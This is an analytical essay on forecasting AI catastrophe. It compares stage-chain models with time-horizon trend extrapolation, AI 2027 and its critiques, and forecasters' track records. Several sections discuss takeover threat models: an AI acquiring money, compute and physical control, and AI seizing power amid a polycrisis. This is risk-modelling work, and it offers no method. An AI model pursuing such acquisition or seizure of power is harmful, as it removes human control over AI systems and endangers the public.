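Carlsmith's argument gives each premise a probability but no date of its own, so it can't show whether a safeguard would come in time. To correct this, *Safety timelines* takes each year in which advanced AI might arrive and multiplies the risk by the chance that nobody has found a way to make AI safe by then. If the risk is about 29%, that forecast's average, a 40% chance of a working solution by a given year would lower that year's risk to about 17%.

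Froolow, a modeller with a background in health economics, built a fuller version as a simulated race between three kinds of outcome:

- **Catastrophe from out-of-control AI** follows Carlsmith's premises, with a waiting time between each step and the next.
- **Successful alignment** means a method of making AI systems do what people intend that is good enough to reduce the risk of losing control to zero.
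- **An unrelated catastrophe** includes a permanent totalitarian government, a disaster such as a pandemic or asteroid, and the deliberate use of AI to kill or subjugate people.

The probabilities and dates came from Froolow's 2022 survey of people concerned about AI risk. Respondents gave a 17.8% chance of catastrophe if advanced AI is invented, a little over half of it from AI out of human control. Their median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and their median date for alignment was 2060.

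A model that used only these medians would always put alignment a few years after catastrophe. But the survey answers varied widely, and about a fifth put alignment first. Froolow therefore ran the simulation thousands of times, drawing the dates at random from the answers and recording which outcome came first. The probability of each step stayed fixed at its survey average, so any change in the result would come from the timing.

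The estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%. Some of this fall came from other disasters happening first, so not all of it is a gain in safety. Moving the date of invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because it left more time for alignment.

A competing outcome with a rate of about 0.04 a year, or once in 25 years, would also lower the baseline chain's eventual risk by a third. The effect in Froolow's simulation is therefore modest, but large enough that it was a mistake to leave timing out of a model meant to estimate risk by a given date.

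The direction of the result is more convincing than its size. Any competing outcome that sometimes comes first must lower the estimate, but the 6.7% figure depends on guesses by people who already worried about AI. Froolow had no special expertise in survey design and described some of the questions as ambiguous. The simulation also treats alignment as a single event that removes all risk, although partial or temporary solutions are at least as plausible.

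Changing how a model handles uncertain probabilities can matter as much as changing how it handles time. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimated the risk from out-of-control AI at only about 1.6%, and argued that averages mislead when the plausible values of a probability differ by factors of ten or more. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%. The average is about 10%, but there is an even chance that the true risk is a hundred times smaller. Pointing this out helps to describe the uncertainty, but a government deciding whether to buy protection should still care about the average, because it takes into account the 20% case, where protection would matter.

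### When safety is the long chain

Carlsmith's six premises make catastrophe the outcome that needs many things to happen. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, argues that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, and puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. The requirements fall into three groups:

- The world has to allow a solution. At least one leading organisation needs a workable plan and enough time to carry it out, and governments must not get in its way.
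- Researchers have to solve the technical problem. They need to notice every fatal difficulty early enough to fix it, and do much of the work before they have an advanced system to study.
- The organisation itself has to behave well. Its managers must be able to tell real solutions from false ones under great pressure, and its staff must not leak the technology.

The baseline chain can show how much this matters. The safeguard with a rate of 0.1 a year was a single step that took ten years on average. Suppose that safety instead requires five stages of its own, each with a rate of 0.5 a year. It still takes ten years on average, but the results are different:

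| Safeguard | Catastrophe by year 5 | By year 10 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 56% | 100% |
| One step, ten years on average | 7% | 29% | 40% |
| Five stages, ten years on average | 10% | 40% | 50% |

A one-stage safeguard has a reasonable chance of arriving within a few years, but a five-stage safeguard almost never arrives that soon. If safety needed ten stages, catastrophe would come first in 91% of cases. Each completed stage is equally likely to count toward safety or catastrophe, so this is the chance of at least five heads in fourteen coin tosses.

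Multiplying the chances of meeting many safety requirements could exaggerate the danger, just as multiplying the chances of many steps towards catastrophe can understate it. Soares accepts that the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. A world competent enough to meet one requirement is more likely to meet the others, and a very good technical solution might make some of the political requirements unnecessary. But Soares doubts that the world is competent, citing the American government's early response to COVID-19, which included a ban on private testing.

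Much of the disagreement is about whether a highly capable AI would cause a catastrophe. A commenter called titotal objected that the list assumes an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, which may be quite unlikely. Rob Bensinger, who edited the post, replied that human intelligence is probably easy to surpass by a wide margin. His example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about the board game Go after about three days of playing against itself. This is good evidence that machines can quickly surpass people at a game with fixed rules, but much weaker evidence about a contest for factories, money and armies, where a program can't play millions of practice rounds.

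If, as Soares argues, one failure by the defenders is enough to cause catastrophe, each added requirement for safety makes catastrophe more likely. In Carlsmith's framing, the requirements are for catastrophe, so adding more makes it less likely. Which framing is correct depends on whether the world would be safe if nobody did anything and how often people could fail and still recover, not on how the requirements are listed.

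### Several routes at once

A catastrophe may also have more than one possible route. The baseline chain describes an AI system that gains money, computing power and machines, but a terrorist group might use AI to make a biological weapon without completing most of those stages. Webster gives the general rule. If the routes are independent, the world avoids catastrophe only by surviving every one of them, so the survival probabilities multiply:

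S(t) = S₁(t) × S₂(t) × … × Sₙ(t).

The hazards therefore add:

h(t) = h₁(t) + h₂(t) + … + hₙ(t).

The baseline chain has an 89.1% chance of being unfinished at year 5. With ten separate routes like it, the chance that all ten are unfinished is 0.891¹⁰, or 32%, so the chance of a catastrophe by then rises from 11% to 68%. The median time to catastrophe falls from 9.3 years to 4.3.

Real routes would share some of their stages. Many of them would start with AI systems that can work for long periods and do research, and if these capabilities are late, every route is late. In the table below, the ten routes share their first few stages and then separate:

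| Stages that all ten routes share | Chance of catastrophe by year 5 |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| First | 56% |
| First two | 44% |
| First three | 33% |
| First four | 22% |
| All five | 11% |

Each stage that the routes share lowers their combined risk by about eleven percentage points. If ten routes shared the two research stages, the risk of catastrophe by year 5 would still be four times that of a single route, but treating the ten as independent would overestimate it by half.

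A slow route can matter more than its average time suggests if it has few stages. For example, adding a route with two stages, each taking ten years on average, raises the chance of a catastrophe in the first year from 0.017% to about 0.5%, even though that route takes twice as long on average as the baseline. The chance of a catastrophe by year 10 rises much less in proportion, from 56% to 68%.

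Adding hazards also fails when one route affects another. Webster describes a case in which the first step on either of two routes blocks the other. In AI policy, by contrast, reducing one risk can increase another. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that restricting access to the most advanced models may reduce some risks but increase the danger that a few people gain too much power. Sharing the technology widely may reduce that danger but increase the other risks.

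A policy can make a catastrophe considerably more likely even if it leaves the average stage rate unchanged. Suppose two independent routes, each like the baseline chain, together give a 21% chance of a catastrophe by year 5. A policy then halves the stage rates on one route, to 0.25 a year, and raises those on the other by half, to 0.75. The average rate is still 0.5, but the combined chance rises to 33% because the risk from the faster route rises far more than the risk from the slower one falls.

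### A catastrophe without fixed stages

Some routes to catastrophe may have no required stages. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a catastrophe that develops from several harms that worsen one another, including cyberattacks, disinformation, new weapons, unemployment, accidents and the concentration of wealth. None of these harms has to be extreme, and they can come in any order or all at once. The account resembles the accumulative route described earlier, but explains in more detail how one harm could worsen the rest.

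The main mechanism is that society loses its ability to respond. High unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken governments. Repeated emergencies could use up money, staff and public patience, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals. Rich people might be able to protect themselves from the damage and so have less reason to fix it. Disinformation could make it harder for people to agree on what had gone wrong.

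Taking longer to resolve crises could be dangerous even if crises became no more common. Suppose that one crisis begins each year on average, at random, and takes six months to resolve. Four or more crises will overlap only 0.18% of the time. If a weakened society needs a year to resolve each crisis, four or more will overlap 1.9% of the time, about eleven times as often. Any four crises count, in any order. If overlapping crises slow the response further, crises will overlap even more often.

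Bales suggests three ways this could end in a permanent catastrophe. A few people, companies or governments could gain lasting control. Societies could hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody could take them back. Or an AI system could seize power more easily because people were too divided or exhausted to stop it. Bales claims only that each is plausible enough to study, not that any is likely. Bales also deliberately concentrates on harms and sets aside ways AI might help, such as improving computer defences or making governments more effective, so the argument can't be used to estimate a probability.

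Adding more stages to the Armitage-Doll model can't make it represent this kind of catastrophe. Problems such as disinformation and inequality are matters of degree, they can improve as well as worsen, and the damage from each depends on the others. A forecaster could add such a crisis as a separate route with its own hazard, but would have to estimate that hazard from something other than a count of capabilities.

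A crisis of this kind could also shorten the baseline chain. In a country that had already handed its factories and armed forces to AI systems, an AI system would not need to acquire the fifth capability, large-scale physical action. Removing that stage would raise the chance of finishing the chain by year 5 from 11% to 24%, even if no AI system had become more capable.

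## How the model compares with other forecasting methods

The main alternative to counting stages is extrapolating a trend. A forecaster picks an ability that researchers can measure, assumes it will keep growing at about its recent pace, and chooses the level at which AI could do something important. The forecast is the date when the trend reaches that level. The forecaster doesn't have to decide how many steps lie in between, and can correct the forecast with each new measurement. The best-known recent forecasts of this kind rely on METR's time horizon.

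### What the time horizon measures

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate an AI agent's 50% time horizon. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. The agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate against the human times. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

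The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The agent's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, so its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

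For several years the horizon doubled about every seven months, but since 2024 it has doubled roughly every four months. METR found that an exponential curve fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. The horizon for 80% success has grown at about the same rate as the horizon for 50% success. Ududec finds this puzzling, because one might expect reliable performance to improve more slowly.

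The latest horizon estimates are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contains few tasks that long. Suppose the level that matters is one working month, or 167 hours, and the horizon doubles every four months. AI would reach that level in 15 months starting from twelve hours, but in 20 months starting from 5.3 hours and in 5 months starting from 66.

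In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents newer evidence. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

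The doubling time seems to be more reliable than the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%. However, a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the horizon doubles every four months, that would shift the date it reaches a given threshold by about five months.

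Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

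The choice of tasks matters even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months of progress at the recent pace. A forecaster who uses a trend doesn't have to count stages but must decide which tasks to measure and what level is high enough.

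### Two forecasts with nearly the same curve

Suppose an ability has to double ten times before AI can cause a catastrophe. Suppose also that the doubling time has a median of six months and that its natural logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4, so there is about a two-thirds chance that the doubling time is between 4 and 9 months. The median arrival time is then ten times six months, or five years. Arrival within 2.5 years would require a doubling time of three months or less, which has a 4% chance.

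A chain of five equal stages has the same median if each stage rate is 0.93 a year instead of the baseline 0.5. The two forecasts are hard to tell apart except at the start:

| Year | Trend with ten doublings | Five-stage chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.27% |
| 2.5 | 4% | 9% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 7.5 | 84% | 83% |
| 10 | 96% | 96% |

The similarity is partly a coincidence, because the two forecasts are uncertain for different reasons. The trend forecast assumes steady progress at an unknown pace, while the chain assumes that the pace is known exactly but the time each stage takes is random. Watching progress can resolve uncertainty about the pace, but a forecaster can't learn from it how long a memoryless wait will last.

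The forecasts therefore start to differ as soon as new evidence comes in. Suppose measurements over the first year show a doubling time of four months, with an error of about 20%. Combining this with the original estimate gives about 4.3 months, and the chance of arrival by year 5 rises from 50% to 97%. If the measurements show nine months instead, the chance falls to 3%.

Someone using the five-stage chain would ignore these measurements and count only the completed stages. After the first year, the chance of finishing the chain by year 5 would be 32% with no stages complete, 51% with one, and 72% with two. If no stage was complete, the estimate would be 32% whether progress that year had been very fast or very slow.

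This is a strong reason to prefer a trend when a good measure exists. If the measure is poor, a forecaster who relies on the trend becomes confident about the wrong thing. For example, a time horizon is relevant to the first two stages of the baseline chain, unsupervised work and automated research, but not to whether AI systems can run factories.

A forecaster could combine the methods by using a trend for the first two stages and random waits for the other three. Suppose the trend reaches the end of the second stage after four years on average, as in the baseline chain, with the same relative uncertainty as before. The chance of finishing all five stages by year 5 is then about 6%, compared with 11% for the baseline, because the first two stages are less likely to both be very quick.

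### How AI 2027 used the trend

In April 2025, a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) supplied the modelling behind the scenario's dates. It forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that does the coding work of AI research 30 times faster than a company's best engineer and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 times as many copies as it has engineers.

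Their simpler method started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The two forecasters disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of human work, and Lifland's was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. They gave 40% to 45% of the weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table shows what these choices imply before any further adjustment:

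| Required horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years | 23 | 104 months | 41 months |

The number of doublings, like the number of stages in a chain, is a guess about how much progress remains. Changing the number of doublings shifts the forecast by years if the doubling time is constant, but hardly at all if doubling times shrink.

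Lifland and Jurkovic then added time to make the system cheap and fast, and shortened the whole period to allow for AI speeding up research. This method gave both a median of 2027. After considering other factors, their medians were 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic.

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a second method, which is the published AI forecasting method most similar to a stage model. It begins when AI matches the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. AI then has to pass a series of milestones, each strictly harder than the last, such as handling very large codebases or working without ready-made tests. They estimated the number of months between milestones and added them up.

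At the 2024 pace of progress, the central estimates for the seven gaps add up to 33 months for Jurkovic, 43 for Lifland and 75 for two professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. The highest total is more than twice the lowest, even though everyone used the same list of milestones.

The method avoids two of the Armitage-Doll assumptions by treating the gaps as correlated and giving each gap its own degree of uncertainty. With an exponential wait, the top of the 80% interval is always 22 times the bottom. Lifland's interval was narrower for managing several projects at once (0.5 to 4 months, a ratio of 8) and wider for working without external feedback (0.8 to 45 months, a ratio of about 56). A stage model can express judgements like these directly if its waits don't have to be exponential.

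### titotal's critique

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, examined the code and found the modelling badly flawed. In titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the main target is the curve with shrinking doubling times. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, even infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The horizon becomes infinite on that date wherever it starts. When another critic lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

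The 10% figure therefore determines much of the result, but the original model included no uncertainty about it and little justification for it. The data couldn't justify it either. When titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points, both fitted very well. By 2030, however, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

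titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022 because of help from AI, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate for the effect on algorithmic progress was 3% to 30%. In the preferred method, a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores appeared to predict when AI would match the best experts, but the simulation never used it. The forecasters had entered their own dates instead.

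The authors paid titotal $500 and accepted several of these points. The poor result from running the model backwards came mostly from a coding error. Halfway to the superhuman coder, the code multiplied the pace of progress by about 3.1 instead of the intended 1.9. Correcting this moved the median nine months later. All the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted moved Lifland's median under the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%.

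AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the use of a curve in which time horizons grow faster than exponentially. It argues that an AI system better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon by definition, so if such a system is possible, growth must at some point be faster than exponential. It also argues that long tasks resemble one another more than short ones do, since they all require planning, dividing up the work and correcting mistakes, so progress on one long task should carry over to others.

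The first argument is sound if such a system is possible, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins. Lifland tested the 10% figure against personal intuition by first estimating how much easier later doublings would be, then calculating the rate those estimates implied. Comparing hours with weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less progress than the last, and comparing weeks with years implied 30%, which is a wide range for such an important number.

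A better answer to the objection about the starting point is that if doublings get easier as AI improves, a less capable system should have a longer doubling time. A forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should therefore also lengthen the first doubling, which moves the whole curve later.

They also defended forecasting itself. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about AI, even without naming a date. They think "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". titotal recommends making plans that would work under extreme uncertainty instead of relying on a forecast. The authors agree that plans should be robust, but say that these should also cover very early dates.

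### Which criticisms also apply to stage models

In the baseline chain, where rates are constant, each additional stage left to complete delays the expected date by two years. But if each stage speeds up the next, the expected total time can stay below a fixed limit however many stages remain, which is a weakness the chain then shares with the AI 2027 curve. When each wait was a third shorter than the one before, the average total never reached six years. Titotal's figure of 45 months comes from the same kind of sum, a geometric series.

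The criticism about fixed numbers also applies to the baseline chain, which includes no uncertainty about the number of stages or their rates. Both affect the answer as strongly as the 10% figure affected AI 2027. This is at least easy to see in a stage model, because there are only two numbers to vary.

Stage models are weaker on fit to data. Eleven data points were too few to determine the shape of a curve, and the baseline chain has even fewer, with at most one or two completed stages, so nobody can usefully test it against the past. The unused RE-Bench curve is also a warning that a forecaster could choose rates to produce a date they already believe in, and the Erlang formula would make that date look calculated.

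### The later AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model predicts several milestones, including the Automated Coder, which is reached when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the AI 2027 model did, largely because it assumes that AI will speed up research less before then.

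The new model was still very sensitive to the shape of the curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing only the number that controls whether doublings get easier could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The paper's simpler model has 8 adjustable numbers instead of 33.

New measurements soon changed the forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo reduced his estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and the required 80% horizon from three years to one. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

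By August the group no longer wanted to depend on time horizons alone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added forecasts based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's simple version of the uplift method shows how it works:

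1. AI currently makes engineers about 2 times as fast, which is a gain of 1 over working without AI.
2. An Automated Coder would make them about 20 times as fast, a gain of 19.
3. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings.
4. At five months per doubling, that takes about 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

The three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, though they all extend trends from the same period of fast progress. The three authors' overall forecasts for the Automated Coder still differed a great deal:

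| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Less than three months later they changed their forecasts again, after METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Using that study, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive of the three August forecasts, Kokotajlo's, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone than the Automated Coder, to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Their extrapolations range from February 2027 to mid-2028.

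No one announced that a stage had been completed between August and November, so a forecaster using a constant-rate chain would have moved the expected date three months later. The trend forecasters moved theirs to a much earlier date. They were right to respond to such a surprising measurement, but they gave a lot of weight to one heavily redacted METR study, and METR itself would not have been surprised if the true acceleration, from all causes, were anywhere between 1.3 and 3.

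### How well people have forecast AI

Forecasts based on judgement are another alternative. They can take in evidence that no formula includes, and some of them now have a record that we can check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
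| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts on the first two questions were higher than most. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

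The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an unsolved problem of the calibre of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Even a reasonable forecast can go wrong quickly. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon at the end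 of the year was 24 hours, but by early March Cotra already thought this was much too low.

These results are good evidence that people underestimated the pace of AI in 2025 and 2026, but weaker evidence of a permanent bias. Faster general progress raises test scores, time horizons and revenue together, so five misses in the same direction are not independent. Todd gives a similar explanation for forecasting too little progress. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts were often halfway between that trend and the older, slower one.

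Forecasters did better on the wider effects of AI than on its capabilities, which arrived earlier than they expected. Todd and most others expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. A forecaster who is good at predicting when capabilities will arrive may therefore be poor at predicting when their economic effects will, and vice versa.

### What the scores can't test

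All of these forecasts concern capabilities, money or use. The scores can't measure how well anyone predicts the date of a catastrophe, because no catastrophe has occurred.

Waiting for more data doesn't help much in telling which forecast is better, because years without a catastrophe are weak evidence, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody left to compare the forecasts. Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 5%. Ten years without a catastrophe would favour the first by a factor of only 1.7, and it would take about sixty years to reach a factor of 20.

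A good record of forecasting capabilities is still relevant, because someone who dates the stages badly will probably also misdate a catastrophe that depends on them. But someone could correctly predict the month of all five stages and still be wrong about whether a catastrophe follows. The probability of that last step is 8% according to Carlsmith's figures and 100% in the baseline chain, and checking forecasts of stage dates can't show which is more accurate.

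### How to test a stage model

The part of a stage model that concerns capabilities can be tested. The modeler would first publish the stages, their rates, the order in which they must occur, and which are already complete. The modeler would also define each stage precisely enough for an independent panel to decide when it was finished. Other forecasters would then use simpler methods to predict the same completion dates.

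The most important comparisons are with a trend and with a constant hazard. Comparing the stage model with a trend tests whether counting stages adds anything to measuring progress. Under a constant hazard, each milestone's chance of arriving is the same every year from the start, whatever else has happened. If the stage model doesn't forecast better than the constant hazard, its stages don't improve the forecast.

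Take the third stage of the baseline chain, which has a median date of 5.3 years. Here are the chances that the three methods give to different dates if they all have that median and the trend has the same spread as before:

| Method | During year 2 | During year 6 | After year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage model | 7% | 12% | 12% |
| Constant hazard | 11% | 6% | 27% |
| Trend | 0.7% | 18% | 6% |

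A standard score for these forecasts is the logarithm of the probability each method gave to what happened. If the third stage finished in year 6, the trend would have given that outcome 1.5 times the probability that the stage model did, and the stage model would have given it nearly twice the probability that the constant hazard did. If it finished in year 2, the stage model would have given that outcome more than 9 times the probability that the trend did. The scores for several stages can be added, provided that each forecast takes into account the stages already complete.

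The spacing of the stages would help distinguish a steady trend from random waits, even if the forecaster had the general pace wrong. A steady trend with evenly spaced thresholds produces roughly equal waits between stages, whereas exponential waits are very irregular. If four exponential waits have the same rate, the chance that the longest is less than twice the shortest is only 1 in 35, whatever the rate is. Four evenly spaced completions would be strong evidence against random waits, as long as nobody had chosen the stages after seeing the dates.

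The order in which the stages finish would be a still sharper test, because dates alone can't show whether the stages must happen in sequence. If all five stages are under way together at equal rates, the chance that the first two finish in the registered order is 1/5 × 1/4, or 1 in 20. If the order is strict, that sequence is certain, so observing it would favour strict order by a factor of 20. One stage finishing out of turn would refute strict order.

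Nobody seems to have run a test like this on a stage model of AI. The closest comparison is the grading of AI 2027, a scenario with many dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions for 2025 with events and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. With more data, they raised the figure to 75% in July, and in August they put it at 70% to 90%.

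That record is unusually open for such a bold forecast, but it tests less than the proposed comparison would. The authors graded themselves, the scenario gave single dates instead of probabilities, and they graded no rival forecast. The result also depends on how the grades are averaged. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

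The baseline chain is too slow to test conveniently, since four stages take eight years on average and, in the simplest version of the model, the fifth is the catastrophe itself. A more practical test would register a dozen smaller milestones, each expected to take about six months, such as an AI agent running a small business for a quarter without help, or robots assembling other robots from delivered parts. If the milestones came one after another, about six would be complete within three years, which would be enough for a first indication of whether AI capabilities arrive at random, as the steps do in the cancer model, or follow a steady trend.
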